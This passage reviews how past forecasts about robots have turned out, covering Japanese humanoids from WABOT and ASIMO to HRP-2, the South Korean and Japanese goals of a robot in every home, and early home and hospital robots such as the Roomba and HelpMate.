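The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When respondents were asked for the year in which human-level AI would have a 50 percent chance of existing, the median answer was 40 years away. When respondents were asked for the probability of human-level AI in 40 years, the median answer was only 30 percent. The effect on the narrow tasks was less consistent. Levermore examined ten of them and found that asking for a probability implied a later date for five, an earlier date for two, and the same date for three.

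Three of the 32 tasks needed a robot body. The first was to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical employee of a clothes shop. The median researcher expected this in less than six years (by early 2022), but no robot came close by then. Robots now fold clothes in many demonstrations, but generally more slowly than a shop employee. The definition of "feasible" does little to excuse the forecast, because several well-funded companies have been trying to build such a robot.

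The second task was to assemble any Lego set from its pieces and instructions, using ordinary robot hardware. The median forecast was around the end of 2024, and no robot could do it then either.

The third task was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets, which the researchers expected in about 2028. In April 2026 a humanoid made by the Chinese phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in a little over 50 minutes, faster than any person has run that distance. At the same pace it would cover five kilometres in about 12 minutes, also faster than any person. The researchers were therefore about two years too pessimistic about running, but they were too optimistic about both tasks that need hands.

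## Japanese humanoid robots from WABOT to ASIMO and HRP-2

Japan's humanoid robots could walk well long before they could do much with their hands. By the late 1990s Honda had a robot that could climb stairs, but nobody had one that could do housework. What each prototype proved depends partly on how much of it a person controlled.

### Waseda's WABOT robots

Four laboratories at Waseda University in Tokyo started the WABOT project in 1970. The engineer Ichiro Kato became the project's best-known member. The laboratories eventually wanted to build a "personal robot" as much like a person as possible. Waseda University's *WABOT* describes WABOT-1, completed in 1973, as the world's first full-scale humanoid. It walked on two legs, judged the distance and direction of objects with artificial eyes and ears, carried things in hands with touch sensors, and could communicate in Japanese.

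Waseda also repeats an estimate that WABOT-1 had the mental faculties of an eighteen-month-old child. This is hard to take literally, since children of that age can climb onto a sofa, find a toy under a blanket and pick up new words every week. WABOT-1 did prove that legs, hands, vision and speech could be combined in one machine. Yoshida recalls in *Humanoid Robots* that many researchers at the time still thought of humanoids as science fiction.

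WABOT-2 (1984) was built only to play the electronic organ, which it did sitting down, using its legs for the pedals. Waseda's walking machine was by then a separate project, though Ahl (1984), in *Dr. Kato and his amazing robot friends*, thought the two might someday be combined. *Automated Recognition System of Musical Score* (Matsushima, Kanamori and Ohteru, 1985) describes how WABOT-2 used a camera to read printed music in about 15 seconds. The robot had 50 joints and, according to Waseda University's *Artificial Arms and Hands*, could tap a key 15 times a second. It could also listen to a singer and change key to match.

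Kato thought WABOT-2 played like a professional organist, while the university, on its own page, mentions only tunes of average difficulty. An organ is easy for a robot hand to play because every key is always in the same position and the robot never has to pick anything up. WABOT-2 showed that robot fingers could be fast and well coordinated, but it gave little evidence that they could handle loose objects, as in washing dishes.

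Kato (1988), in *21st Century Developed by Robots*, expected the 1990s to bring a variety of robots with sensors and some intelligence, each built for a single purpose and used mainly in industry. He forecast that personal robots would follow roughly twenty years later and would probably number 10 million or more. They would do many different things for ordinary people at home, in medicine and in education.

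Kato knew that this would be difficult. In the year that *Mind Children* appeared, he made an observation very close to Moravec's paradox, but he expected engineers to solve the hard problems "one after another". He was right that single-purpose machines would come first. The robots that people have bought for their homes in large numbers are mostly vacuum cleaners, and the personal robots he predicted have not yet become common. He gave no deadline for the 10 million.

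### Static walking, dynamic walking and the zero moment point

WABOT-1 was a static walker, always keeping its centre of mass above the foot or feet on the ground. A static walker can stop at any moment without falling over, but it is very slow. People walk dynamically, so for part of each step their centre of mass is in front of the supporting foot and they are falling forwards until the other foot lands.

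A dynamic walker therefore needs a different test of balance, and most engineers have used the zero moment point (ZMP). This is the point on the ground where the combined effect of the robot's weight and its acceleration does not tip it in any direction. The foot stays flat as long as this point is under the sole. Yoshida gives a formula for a simplified robot whose mass is all at one point, at a constant height:

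ZMP = *x* − (*z* / *g*) × *a*

Here *x* is how far the centre of mass is in front of the ankle, *z* is its height, *a* is its forward acceleration and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared.

Suppose the centre of mass is 80 centimetres high, and the sole reaches from 10 centimetres behind the ankle to 14 centimetres in front of it. The robot leans until its centre of mass is 20 centimetres in front of the ankle. If it tries to hold that pose, *a* is zero and the formula gives 20 centimetres, which is beyond the toes, so the robot topples. If its body is instead accelerating forwards at 1 metre per second squared, the second term is about 8 centimetres and the ZMP is 12 centimetres in front of the ankle, under the sole. The foot stays flat, but the robot must put its other foot down in time to avoid falling. At 4 metres per second squared, the ZMP would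 be about 13 centimetres behind the ankle, and the robot would tip back over its heel.

Real floors are uneven, so even a robot that follows a perfect plan starts to tip. To correct this, Honda copied three things people do when they stumble. First, the robot presses down with its toes or heel to push itself upright. This works only for small errors, because the push cannot come from outside the sole. Second, if the robot is still falling forwards, it accelerates its upper body forwards even harder, which moves the planned ZMP back, as in the formula, and produces a force that tips it backwards. Third, because its body is then too far ahead of its feet, it takes a longer step to catch up.

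### Honda from P2 to ASIMO

Honda began its research in 1986. Hirai, in *The Honda humanoid robot* (1999), writes that the company first planned a wheeled robot with two arms, but changed its mind because a domestic robot would have to get around furniture and go up and down stairs. The engineers then studied how people walk. They found that people could walk without toes but could not climb stairs with fixed knees, so they gave the robot hips, knees and ankles but no toes.

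Honda's first pair of robot legs took five seconds per step. By 1993 the company had built legs that walked at 4.7 kilometres an hour and could climb stairs. It kept the work secret until December 1996, when it showed P2, a complete humanoid with its own computer and batteries. Yoshida describes the announcement as "a brutal shock to many researchers".

Two-legged robots at Honda and Waseda had walked dynamically before Honda's P2. *Autonomous Walking Humanoid that Astonished the World*, a short history in a robotics journal, claims that none had, although its own table lists dynamic walking by Honda's earlier legs. P2's advance was to walk dynamically without a cable, on stairs and slopes, and to recover when someone pushed it. Moravec (1998), in *P2, an embryonic universal robot*, noted that walking was P2's most advanced skill so far.

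| | Height | Weight | Top speed | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 (1996) | 182 cm | 210 kg | – | 15 minutes |
| P3 (1997) | 160 cm | 130 kg | 2 km/h | about 30 minutes |
| ASIMO (2000) | 120 cm | 43 kg | 1.6 km/h | about 30 minutes |
| ASIMO (2011) | 130 cm | 48 kg | 9 km/h | – |

Hirai considered P2 too big and heavy to work among people, particularly in Japan. For P3, Honda replaced much of the aluminium with magnesium and put small computers near the joints, which cut the number of wires in the control system from 650 to 30. The power needed for walking fell from 2,750 watts to 786. ASIMO was much lighter than P3, but its battery lasted only about half an hour (Komatsu, *Research and Development Trends in Robot Technology*, 2004), which was enough for a stage show but far too short for a day's cleaning.

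### What Honda promised

Honda's engineers had a clear idea of what the robots were for, but they rarely predicted when the robots would be able to do it. Hirai wanted robots that would "coexist and collaborate with humans", and warned that it would be a long time before a humanoid did any job better than a person. He thought that if companies chose the wrong applications, people would be disappointed and development would suffer. At ASIMO's launch, Honda (2000) quoted its president, Hiroyuki Yoshino, as hoping to create "a partner for people".

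Honda's *Creating New Mobility* comes closest to giving a date, describing ASIMO as designed to function in people's living environment "in the near future". Masato Hirose, the engineer who had led the work on walking, told Time to imagine a machine "as versatile as a human" that worked around the clock and did all the household chores. A Honda spokeswoman was more careful, telling Computerworld that ASIMO would "someday" help people, perhaps disabled or elderly, in their homes. In the 2014 interview *Next generation*, ASIMO's chief engineer Satoshi Shigemi compared the robot he ultimately wanted to a primary schoolchild who starts helping around the house.

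In a 2022 interview that Honda later updated as *P2, the origin of ASIMO, recognized globally as a milestone* (2026), the engineer Takahide Yoshiike gave a much longer forecast, saying that robots able to move among people as freely as people do would take "another 10 to 20 years, or even longer". Honda's earlier phrase, "the near future", is vague but can hardly mean more than thirty years, so the company was too optimistic about ASIMO. Its engineers' other remarks were hopes without dates, which can't be scored as forecasts.

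### Shows and autonomous work

P2, which Honda and many others call the first autonomous humanoid, carried its own power and kept its own balance, but it was teleoperated in the sense that matters for housework. Hirai explains that an operator watched the view from the robot's cameras and clicked on the place where it should go, and the robot then worked out the steps. For work with its arms, such as using a wrench, one operator with advanced skills moved a master arm and the robot copied the movement.

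ASIMO gradually did more by itself. Honda added software in 2002 for recognising voices and interpreting gestures, but Time's reporter saw it wave and say goodbye "on cue from a Honda employee". Honda (2011) introduced a new version and advertised that it could now keep moving without an operator's control. That version could also unscrew the lid of a bottle and pour the drink into a paper cup, adjusting its grip as the cup got heavier. This was an advance in handling objects, but it does not show that ASIMO could have found the bottle in an unfamiliar kitchen.

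The shows did prove that the legs were reliable. Miraikan's *About the End of Demonstrations by Humanoid Robot ASIMO* gives a total of 15,466 demonstrations at the Tokyo science museum over 20 years. According to Honda's *What We Learned From ASIMO*, the ASIMOs together took more than 33 million steps and covered 7,907 kilometres, or about 24 centimetres a step. But a museum can keep its stage flat and clear and repeat the same programme every day. Honda also began renting ASIMO out in 2001 as a guide for visitors, a job where much of its appeal came from being a famous robot.

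According to The Robot Report, Honda last updated ASIMO in 2011 and decided to stop developing it in 2018. Honda retired the robot in March 2022. Yoshiike cited safety as the reason. ASIMO could usually recover from a bump, but Honda could not guarantee what would happen if it fell where a small child was sitting.

Honda reused ASIMO's technology. The engineers who had worked on ASIMO's hands went on to develop the hands of an "avatar robot", which a person operates from a distance with some help from AI. Ingram (2022), in *Do androids dream of early retirement*, cites a Japanese newspaper and lists self-driving cars and physical therapy devices as other uses. In 1986 Honda had chosen to give its robot legs and arms because it did not want a robot for a limited purpose. It has since given up the idea of one humanoid for every task, at least for now, and wants several kinds of robot with more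 specific functions, because it expects these to help people sooner.

### The Humanoid Robotics Project

Japan's trade ministry ran the Humanoid Robotics Project (HRP) from 1998 to 2002 to try to build an industry on Honda's breakthrough. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) led much of the research. Komatsu gives the budget as ¥5 billion, or about $38 million at the time, less than a third of what Japan had spent on a robot programme in the 1980s.

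The project spent its first two years on a common platform. This was a modified Honda P3 with a remote-control station designed to make the operator feel present inside the robot. From 2000, teams of companies and researchers tried the platform in five applications:

- maintaining industrial plants
- caring for people
- driving industrial vehicles
- looking after buildings and homes
- working outdoors together with a person

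Meanwhile AIST and the company Kawada Industries built HRP-2, which was 154 centimetres tall and weighed 58 kilograms. *Development of Humanoid Robotics Platform HRP-2* (Kanehiro, Kaneko and colleagues, 2003) describes legs designed for rough ground and features meant to limit the damage if the robot fell. AIST (2002) announced that a prototype was the first human-sized humanoid able to lie down and get up again. This was useful because a robot that needs a crane after every fall cannot work alone on a building site.

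HRP-2 helped a person carry furniture and operated a mechanical digger. Torikai (2006), in *Humanoid Robots Continue To Evolve*, wrote that it could climb into a heavy vehicle "by itself" and operate it, but Yoshida describes the digger demonstration as teleoperated. HRP-2 showed that a humanoid robot could use controls made for people, although a remote operator still did much of the seeing and deciding.

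According to *Japanese researchers labor to spawn robot industry* (2002), the project aimed to market, "within a few years", robots that could operate power shovels, assist construction workers and care for the elderly. In *Humanoid and its potential applications*, Tanie and Yokoi (2003) expected the five applications to create new industry.

None of the five became a humanoid product. Yoshida, who worked at AIST, wrote that the project had shown several possibilities but that concrete applications "were still unclear". When he wrote this, after 2015, humanoids were still not in everyday or industrial use. In 2018 AIST was still proposing humanoids for heavy labour on construction sites, and its latest, HRP-5P, was a prototype. HRP-2 itself did reach customers. Kawada Robotics offered the HRP series as a research platform from 2002, and laboratories in Japan and France used it.

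Hirohisa Hirukawa, who led the AIST group, had expected little more than this. His forecasts were much more cautious than those of the programme that paid for the robots. He hoped to sell perhaps ten HRP-2 robots within five years of the project's end. He thought the market would take off after 1,000 sales, but added, "I can't see yet how that will happen." He expected robots to start doing household chores between 2025 and 2050. The first date has passed without a humanoid that can run a household, but the second is still 24 years away.

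In 2006 Hirochika Inoue, Hirukawa's former project leader, still described the robots as future personal assistants for elderly people that would cost about as much as a car. The ministry had begun to have doubts by 2002, when one of its officials said that robots "don't have to be humanoid to be useful in homes" and that its next household robot project would not focus on humanoids. Honda made a similar change of direction well over a decade later. The ministry nevertheless paid for some further humanoid research, including HRP-3, which could withstand dust and rain.

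Komatsu made a similar argument using Moravec's figures. A thousand dollars then bought about 1,000 MIPS, a hundred-thousandth of Moravec's estimate for a person. Komatsu thought computers were too weak to justify giving priority to humanoids merely because legs suit houses, and that engineers should start with the best shape for one task, as the makers of robot vacuums had, and add functions later. By 2003 Japanese companies were already selling machines that did jobs close to the project's five applications without needing a human body, including guard robots and a machine that helped disabled people eat.

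### Why humanoids were not ready for Fukushima

One of the HRP's stated goals was for machines to do the dangerous work of disarming bombs and searching for disaster survivors by the end of the decade. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. No humanoid entered the buildings, although plant inspection was on the project's list of applications and the buildings had the stairs, doors and valves that people cite as reasons for building humanoids.

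The first robot to enter the damaged reactor buildings was PackBot, a small tracked machine from iRobot, the American company that also makes the Roomba. Workers used it by remote control to open doors and measure radiation. iRobot had sold the American military more than 3,500 PackBots and similar machines, according to *Japan's Decline as a Robotics Superpower* (Sakai, 2011). Quince, a Japanese tracked robot, followed after its developers had checked that it could withstand radiation and written manuals for its operators.

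Humanoids had technical problems that tracked robots avoided or had already solved. ASIMO usually walked on level stages, and if it fell in a contaminated building, it might have been impossible to retrieve. Radiation also damages electronics, and Sakai notes that Japanese companies had little experience protecting against this because they avoided military work. In August 2011 *Honda plans nuclear mission for robot* reported that the company hoped to give ASIMO better arms and send it in. In June 2013 Honda instead supplied a survey arm that used some of ASIMO's technology, mounted on a tracked vehicle built by AIST.

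Besides a suitable shape, emergency robots needed maintenance and trained operators. After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999, the Japanese government spent ¥3 billion on six robots for nuclear emergencies, none of them humanoid. Companies built them in about seven months. Electricity companies and nuclear research bodies then judged them unsuitable for immediate use, and there was no money to maintain them or train operators. Mitsubishi dismantled its robots, and one of Hitachi's went to a children's exhibition in Sendai, where the museum had it disabled for safety. In Germany, a sister machine of the programme's French robot was still working in 2011, and a company owned mainly by electricity producers employed about thirty trained operators.

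Masashi Goto, who had helped design reactor containment vessels, told Fortune for *Robots have failed Fukushima Daiichi and Japan* (2013) that neither the industry nor the government would admit such an accident could happen, so neither saw a need for emergency robots. This explains why Japan had no suitable robots of any shape, but it does not show that humanoids could have helped. Nobody had yet shown one doing this kind of work reliably, even without radiation.

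The HRP's forecast about dangerous work was therefore partly right about the date, but the robots that did the work weren't humanoids. By 2010 soldiers were regularly sending robots to deal with bombs, although people still had to do some of this work. The robots ran on tracks, and the successful ones came from an American company with a military customer. Fukushima later prompted an American contest for disaster robots, where teams tried humanoids again.

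### Football by 2050

RoboCup, an international robot football competition that began in 1997, set an unusually testable goal: by 2050, a team of autonomous humanoid robots should beat the reigning human world champions under the normal rules of the game. The date is a target, meant to attract researchers. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) describes the goal as "outlandish" at the time. Humanoids first competed in 2002, and only in limited challenges.

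On 5 July 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, two full teams of humanoid robots played eleven against eleven for the first time. B-Human from Bremen beat HTWK Robots from Leipzig 4–0. Both teams used robots made by Booster Robotics, so they differed mainly in their software. Matches of this size are still unusual. UT Austin (2026) describes its own humanoid matches at the same competition as three against three, with the robots coordinating without a human operator.

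The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* calls the remaining gap "huge". With 24 years left, it is too early to judge whether the target will be met, and the recent speed of humanoid runners makes it look less outlandish than it did in 1997. But running fast in a straight line doesn't test most of the skills football requires, such as controlling a moving ball while an opponent pushes. Robots playing against people would also have to fall over without injuring them, a problem Honda could not solve with ASIMO.

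## Japanese and South Korean targets for robots in every home

In 2005 Chin Dae-je, South Korea's minister for information and communication, said that every household in the country would have a robot in 2020. We Make Money Not Art's *In 2020, every Korean household will have a robot* takes its title from his remark. Unlike RoboCup's target, the South Korean government's has already passed its date. Japan's government did not make the same promise in quite those words, but a Japanese industry body projected an enormous market for household robots, and in 2007 the cabinet adopted a strategy that depicted one at work in an ordinary home.

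### Why the governments wanted household robots

Both countries were ageing quickly. Park (2006), an official of the Korean standards agency, wrote in *로봇기술 및 표준화* that the share of the population aged 65 and over would rise from 7.3 percent in 2003 to 14 percent in 2020. Park expected robots to help with the labour shortage and the care of old people. The South China Morning Post's *I, robot* adds that tight immigration rules kept out foreign domestic workers of the kind that families in Hong Kong could hire. Komatsu describes similar hopes in Japan, where people also wanted robots to watch the house while they were out.

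South Korea was also looking for something new to export. *로봇역사문화연구 (2)*, a history of the government's programme by 이 and 신, reports that the country's technology exports relied heavily on memory chips, screens and mobile phones, and that newer competitors were catching up. The ministry hoped to repeat its success with CDMA, a mobile phone standard. The government had worked closely with companies on CDMA, and the companies then competed to improve the service and later sold abroad. The government had a more recent success with broadband, which it got into 72 percent of households in about five years, according to Onishi (2006) in *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home*.

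But broadband was a misleading precedent. A fast connection was useful immediately because websites, email and online games already existed, so the government mostly had to help companies lay cables and families buy computers. No household robot yet did very much. Cho (2004), writing in *지능형로봇* for the Korean robot industry's association, warned of a wide gap between what the public expected and what the technology could do. Kim Mun Sang, who directed another large Korean robotics programme, told Onishi that networked robots still needed a "killer app" and that conditions would not be right for another five to ten years.

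A target such as Chin's 2020 can be useful even to a minister who thinks the chance of meeting it is one in ten, because companies learn from it where public money will go. Korean officials mixed targets with predictions. According to Onishi, the information ministry predicted robots in every household between 2015 and 2020, while McGee reports in *A Robot Code of Ethics* that a commerce ministry official hoped for the same dates. Oh Sang-rok, who managed the information ministry's robot project, had a "personal goal" of 2010. The two ministries were also quarrelling over control of robotics, which probably gave both a reason to sound ambitious. Chin left office in 2006, long before he could be held to the 2020 target.

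### A cheap robot with its brain elsewhere

Oh's project tried to lower prices with a design called the "ubiquitous robotic companion", or URC. A URC robot sent its harder computing work over the family's broadband connection to a company's servers, so it did not have to carry a powerful computer. When somebody spoke to it, the servers could work out the words and send back an answer or a command. The robot needed little more than sensors, a speaker, wheels and a modest processor, and it could download new programs. Shakey had also relied on a computer elsewhere in the building, but URC households would share servers, which the designers wanted to handle at least 400 users at once.

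The ministry planned prices of $1,000 to $2,000, and Chin explained that the robots could be this cheap because most of their software was outside them. Oh aimed for a "people's robot", as he called it, at about ₩1 million, the bottom of that range.

Four models went on sale in October 2006. According to *네트워크 로봇 산업 현황 및 발전 방향* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2007), which Oh co-wrote, the robots could between them give the news and weather, help children learn, play games and let owners see their home remotely. Only one cleaned, and none of the listed functions involved picking anything up. The best-known model, iRobi-Q, cost about ₩2 million, twice what Oh had wanted.

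Moving the computing to servers was a good idea because servers can run large programs cheaply, and smart speakers now work this way. It did little for housework, though, because in 2006 nobody had a program that could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen on a computer of any size.

### What the families thought

The early trials were much smaller than planned. New Atlas' *Intelligent network based robots on the market in 2005* (2004) reported that robots would greet customers in around 200 post offices by late 2005, and that one type would guard the building and shoot a net at intruders. But the ministry put robots in two post offices and 64 homes, and Oh called the results mixed.

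The main trial came closer to its plan. United Press International's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) described a planned test in 1,000 homes and 40 kindergartens, with robots that would clean, look after pets, read to children and identify visitors. A government agency and the telephone company KT recruited 1,000 households, mostly from big apartment complexes with fibre-optic internet, and provided the service from November 2006 to March 2007.

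Kim, Lee and Yoon (2010), in *Predicting IT-based Robot Adoption in Korea*, compared the families' expectations of the robots with their experience of them. The families answered one questionnaire before the robots arrived and another in April 2007, and 498 people gave usable answers to both. On a five-point scale, they rated the robots' usefulness an average of 1.45 points lower than they had expected. Their general attitude to the robots averaged 2.84, slightly below the midpoint.

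This is a very large drop on a scale that spans only four points. The participants were volunteers who liked trying new technology, so a random sample of Korean families might have been less interested from the start. The volunteers keenest on new technology tended to be the most disappointed.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the robots had delivered the benefits people expected. Their evidence is that people who were less disappointed liked the robots more and were more willing to use one in future. This shows that disappointment mattered, but it cannot show that the robots met expectations, and on average they didn't.

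Oh and his co-authors were more candid in January 2007, while the trial was still running. They wrote that the robots' recognition of speech and surroundings needed more work before it suited real homes, that the robots had far too few programs, and that consumers still found them expensive.

The URC project stopped in 2008, when the government merged the information ministry into the commerce ministry. In a 2019 interview with 이 and 신, Oh still regretted this and thought South Korea had lost a chance to lead the world. He said Pepper, the talking robot the Japanese company SoftBank launched in 2014, followed exactly the model his project had planned. But SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020 after poor sales, so it is weak support for his case.

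### Korean homes in 2020 and since

South Korea missed its target even if every robot vacuum counts. LG Electronics' *LG 로보킹, 국내 누적 판매량 업계 첫 40만대* (2016) puts the company's total domestic sales of robot vacuums at 100,000 by 2011 and 400,000 by April 2016. The 2011 total, a year after the date of Oh's personal goal, was about one for every 170 households. LG had held about half the market since 2011. If its share was also about half before then, Koreans had bought roughly 800,000 robot vacuums by 2016. Even if every machine still worked, that was enough for only about 4 percent of the country's 19 million households. Sales grew after that, but not nearly fast enough to reach the other 96 percent by 2020, and most Korean homes probably still don't have one.

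Excluding robot vacuums, only a tiny share of households have a robot. One of the better-known Korean household robots is Hyodol, a doll-like companion for old people living alone. Koh (2024) mentions it in *Status and Implications of Policies on Intelligent Robotics in Major Countries*, alongside the robot dogs and humanoids at a 2024 trade fair. Local governments and other bodies have handed out more than 10,000 Hyodols, which is less than one per thousand households.

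Nearly every home now has devices that do many of the jobs the ministry had planned for its robots. At a government exhibition in 2007, a researcher told the South China Morning Post that people didn't need a computer in the kitchen because the robot could come in and tell them the recipe. A phone or a smart speaker can now do this, and cheap cameras let people check their homes from work. The ministry was wrong about what form the machines for these jobs would take, and it was too optimistic about housework.

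Household robots did not produce the hoped-for export industry either. By 2007 Samsung had sold only about 3,000 robot vacuums in South Korea. Asia Economy's *Roborock's Throne Shaken* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Roborock has more than half of the Korean market for expensive robot vacuums, while Samsung and LG struggle. South Korea did become a world leader in using factory robots. According to Park, it had 144 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2004. By 2023 it had about 1,000, more than any other country.

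### Japan's trillion-yen market

In 2000 the Japan Robot Association projected that household robots would be worth ¥1.5 trillion a year by 2010 and ¥4.1 trillion by 2025. Komatsu, who reported these figures in 2003, estimated the market at the time to be about ¥5 billion. To reach the 2010 projection, sales had to grow 300-fold in seven years, or about 126 percent a year. After that, growth of only about 7 percent a year would have been enough to reach the 2025 projection.

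AIBO, Sony's robot dog, may have made the association too optimistic. When it went on sale in 1999, the first 3,000 in Japan sold out in about 20 minutes. But AIBO cost ¥250,000, and at that price a market of ¥1.5 trillion a year would require selling six million robot dogs annually. Sony sold a little over 150,000 in total by 2005 and dropped the product in 2006. Japan's entire robot industry, nearly all of it making factory machines, was producing about ¥500 billion a year, so the household robot market would have had to grow to three times that size within a decade.

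There seems to be no official figure for household robots alone in 2010, but in its 2015 robot strategy the Japanese government estimated recent sales of all robots outside manufacturing, including those for hospitals and farms, at about ¥60 billion a year. That is 4 percent of what the association had expected from households alone. The government set a target of ¥1.2 trillion for 2020, which is less than the association had expected from households in 2010.

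The association was far too optimistic about 2025 as well. IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) counts 32.7 million home cleaning robots shipped worldwide that year. They would be worth ¥4.1 trillion only if their price averaged ¥125,000, and Japan accounts for a small part of the world market.

Park cites an even larger projection, made in 1999 by the Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Japanese think tank. The institute expected the robot market to grow by at least 18 percent a year and reach $1.4 trillion in 2020, with a robot in every household. Park called this optimistic, and the figures are hard to reconcile. A market growing 18 percent a year becomes about 32 times larger in 21 years, so this one would have had to start at around $43 billion. In Park's table, six of the largest national markets for industrial robots totaled about $4 billion in 2004. The institute must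 have counted many other things as robots or expected growth much faster than 18 percent.

Park also expected South Korea's robot market to grow from ₩171 billion in 2004 to ₩100 trillion by 2020. The government later set targets for robot sales instead of the number of homes with robots. In *Korea Looks to Become Robot Powerhouse*, Kim (2009) reports a plan to produce ₩20 trillion worth of robots in 2018 and take a fifth of the world market.

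| Projection or target | Amount | Approximate outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Household robots in Japan, 2010 | ¥1.5 trillion | Less than ¥60 billion |
| Robots worldwide, 2020 | $1.4 trillion | $24 billion |
| South Korea's robot market, 2020 | ₩100 trillion | ₩5–6 trillion |
| South Korea's robot production, 2018 | ₩20 trillion | ₩5–6 trillion |

The outcomes depend on what counts as a robot. The worldwide figure, for example, leaves out the cost of installing robots in factories, which can exceed the price of the machines. Even if that figure were tripled, the Mitsubishi projection would still be about twenty times too high.

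### Doubts in Japan

Komatsu's article shows that some Japanese experts never believed in the boom. It drew on a lecture by Masakazu Ejiri, a former chairman of the Robotics Society of Japan, and reported frustration in industry that robot technology had made no real breakthrough. Japan built about 60 percent of the world's industrial robots, but mostly with techniques from the 1960s to the early 1980s. The Japan Robot Association rated Japan above the United States in only one of the advanced technologies that household robots would need, moving on wheels.

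Komatsu blamed the way Japan organised its research. Government projects developed separate components with no clear picture of the finished machine, and university researchers wanted new functions that they could write papers about. Hardly anyone ran long trials outside the laboratory, so nobody learned how reliable the robots were. Komatsu thought the public would be disappointed if the work produced nothing useful. The exception was robot vacuums, which Komatsu correctly expected to spread and become cheaper because people bought them for their usefulness, whereas they bought robot pets out of curiosity.

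Komatsu also asked the government to write new safety rules, because the existing ones kept industrial robots and people apart, which is impossible in a home. The public programmes may have done the most good in this area. The Humanoid Robotics Project produced a research robot but no household product, but Japan later paid for safety testing and took a leading part in writing ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, which appeared in 2014. South Korea issued a national standard for measuring the performance of robot vacuums in 2006.

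### Innovation 25, Moonshot and the new humanoid plans

Japan's cabinet adopted Innovation 25, a long-term strategy, in June 2007 under Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. An interim version a few months earlier included a story set in 2025 about a day in the life of the imaginary Inobe family, whose robot talked with them and helped with the housework. The story was meant to win support for research, and nobody attached a probability to it. If read as a forecast, it was wrong, since hardly any Japanese family had such a robot in 2025.

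The government's present goals are more careful. In 2020 it launched the Moonshot programme, which aims to develop robots by 2050 that learn by themselves, act alongside people and have physical abilities at least equal to theirs. The programme's target for 2030 is robots that behave well under certain conditions and that more than 90 percent of people feel comfortable with. Neither goal includes a number of homes, so a good demonstration could be enough to meet it. One Moonshot project, led by Shigeki Sugano at Waseda University, is building AIREC, a humanoid on wheels meant to cook, clean and care for people. In 2025 Sugano expected it to be ready for care homes and hospitals around 2030, at a price of at least ¥10 million.

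Both countries now talk more about industry than about homes. In April 2025 South Korea's industry ministry formed the K-Humanoid Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research institutes. The alliance wants to build a humanoid by 2028 that weighs less than 60 kilograms and can lift 20. The ministry hopes the country will lead the world in humanoids by 2030. In March 2026 Japan's economy ministry set a target for the country to hold 30 percent of the world market for AI-controlled robots and other machines by 2040.

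Korean families can already buy a humanoid. Asia Economy's *31 Million Won Humanoid and Smart Pet Robots* (2026) reports that the shopping site Lotte ON has begun selling the G1 for about 31 times the price of Oh's people's robot. The G1 is made by the Chinese company Unitree and is best known for a boxing match.

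## Household and hospital robots that reached the market

Edward Fredkin, who directed MIT's computer research laboratory Project MAC, told a 1975 workshop that engineers could build a useful household robot "almost immediately". He predicted that the robot would cost $25,000, that about a million households would buy one, and that the market would exceed a trillion dollars over 30 years. Caltech printed his talk that spring. The 30 years ended in 2005, so most of his forecast can now be compared with sales.

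### Fredkin's household robot

Fredkin's robot would start with "surface care", mainly vacuuming and washing floors. The owner would attach a handle, vacuum a room once, and leave the robot to repeat roughly the same route when nobody was around. If it missed a dirty spot, the owner would reattach the handle and show it. To make the job easier, Fredkin was willing to wire the house with a coil to guide the robot and give it access to a "big computer downtown", much as South Korea's ministry later planned. In time the robot would notice a sock on the floor and take it to the laundry room. He thought making beds wasn't very hard, but setting the table and washing the dishes would be.

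He picked the right first chore, since most of the household robots that people have bought clean floors. Whether engineers could have built his robot in 1975 depends on how much the house was adapted for it. Factory carts could already follow wires, and Shakey's whiskers had stopped it when it bumped into things, so a vacuum that followed a wire around the living room was probably possible. Engineers could not yet have built the sock collector. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum with a small arm for picking up socks, but the arm was still unreliable in reviewers' tests.

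The trillion dollars, which Fredkin called a conservative figure, was a much bolder claim than the million buyers. A million robots at $25,000 would bring in $25 billion, a fortieth of the total. If the price fell to $10,000, as Fredkin hoped, manufacturers would have to sell 100 million robots to reach a trillion dollars, and the United States had only about 70 million households. He seems to have imagined robots becoming as common as second cars.

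By May 2005 the most popular household robot was the Roomba, with 1.2 million sold, according to Network World's *A robot in your future?* (2005). Fredkin's forecast of a million buyers had therefore come true almost on time, but his forecast of a trillion-dollar market was far too high. Buyers paid only $150 to $250 each, and even at $250 the Roombas would have brought in $300 million, less than a three-thousandth of a trillion dollars.

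### Home robots in the 1980s

A few companies tried to sell home robots in the early 1980s. The department store Neiman Marcus offered one called ComRo I for $15,000 in its 1981 Christmas catalogue, and promised that it could take out the trash and walk the dog. In 1983 Nolan Bushnell, a co-founder of the video game company Atari, showed a robot called BOB that he said would fetch drinks, but it never reached the shops.

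The Heath Company had more success with its Hero robots, small wheeled machines with a single arm. By October 1988 it had sold 14,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At Home With Robots*, mostly to universities and vocational training centres. These customers wanted to learn how robots worked, so they did not need a Hero to do housework. The makers of personal robots for the home did much worse, and Joseph Engelberger told the newspaper that "everyone went broke."

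### How HelpMate found its way

Engelberger formed Unimation, the first robot company, in the 1950s and sold General Motors its first robot arm. After selling Unimation to Westinghouse, he started Transitions Research Corporation in Danbury, Connecticut, in 1984. He wanted to build a household servant, but the company's main product became a hospital delivery robot called HelpMate.

The first HelpMate began trials at the 450-bed Danbury Hospital in early 1988, carrying meal trays from the kitchen to the wards. It was a 350-pound box on wheels, with no arms. The nurses called it Roscoe and gave it a security badge.

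HelpMate planned its route using a map of the hospital. As it drove, it estimated its position from the turning of its wheels. These estimates drift because wheels slip and a small error in direction grows with distance, so it also used a camera to find the ceiling lights and work out where it was in the corridor and which way it was facing. It called the lift by radio.

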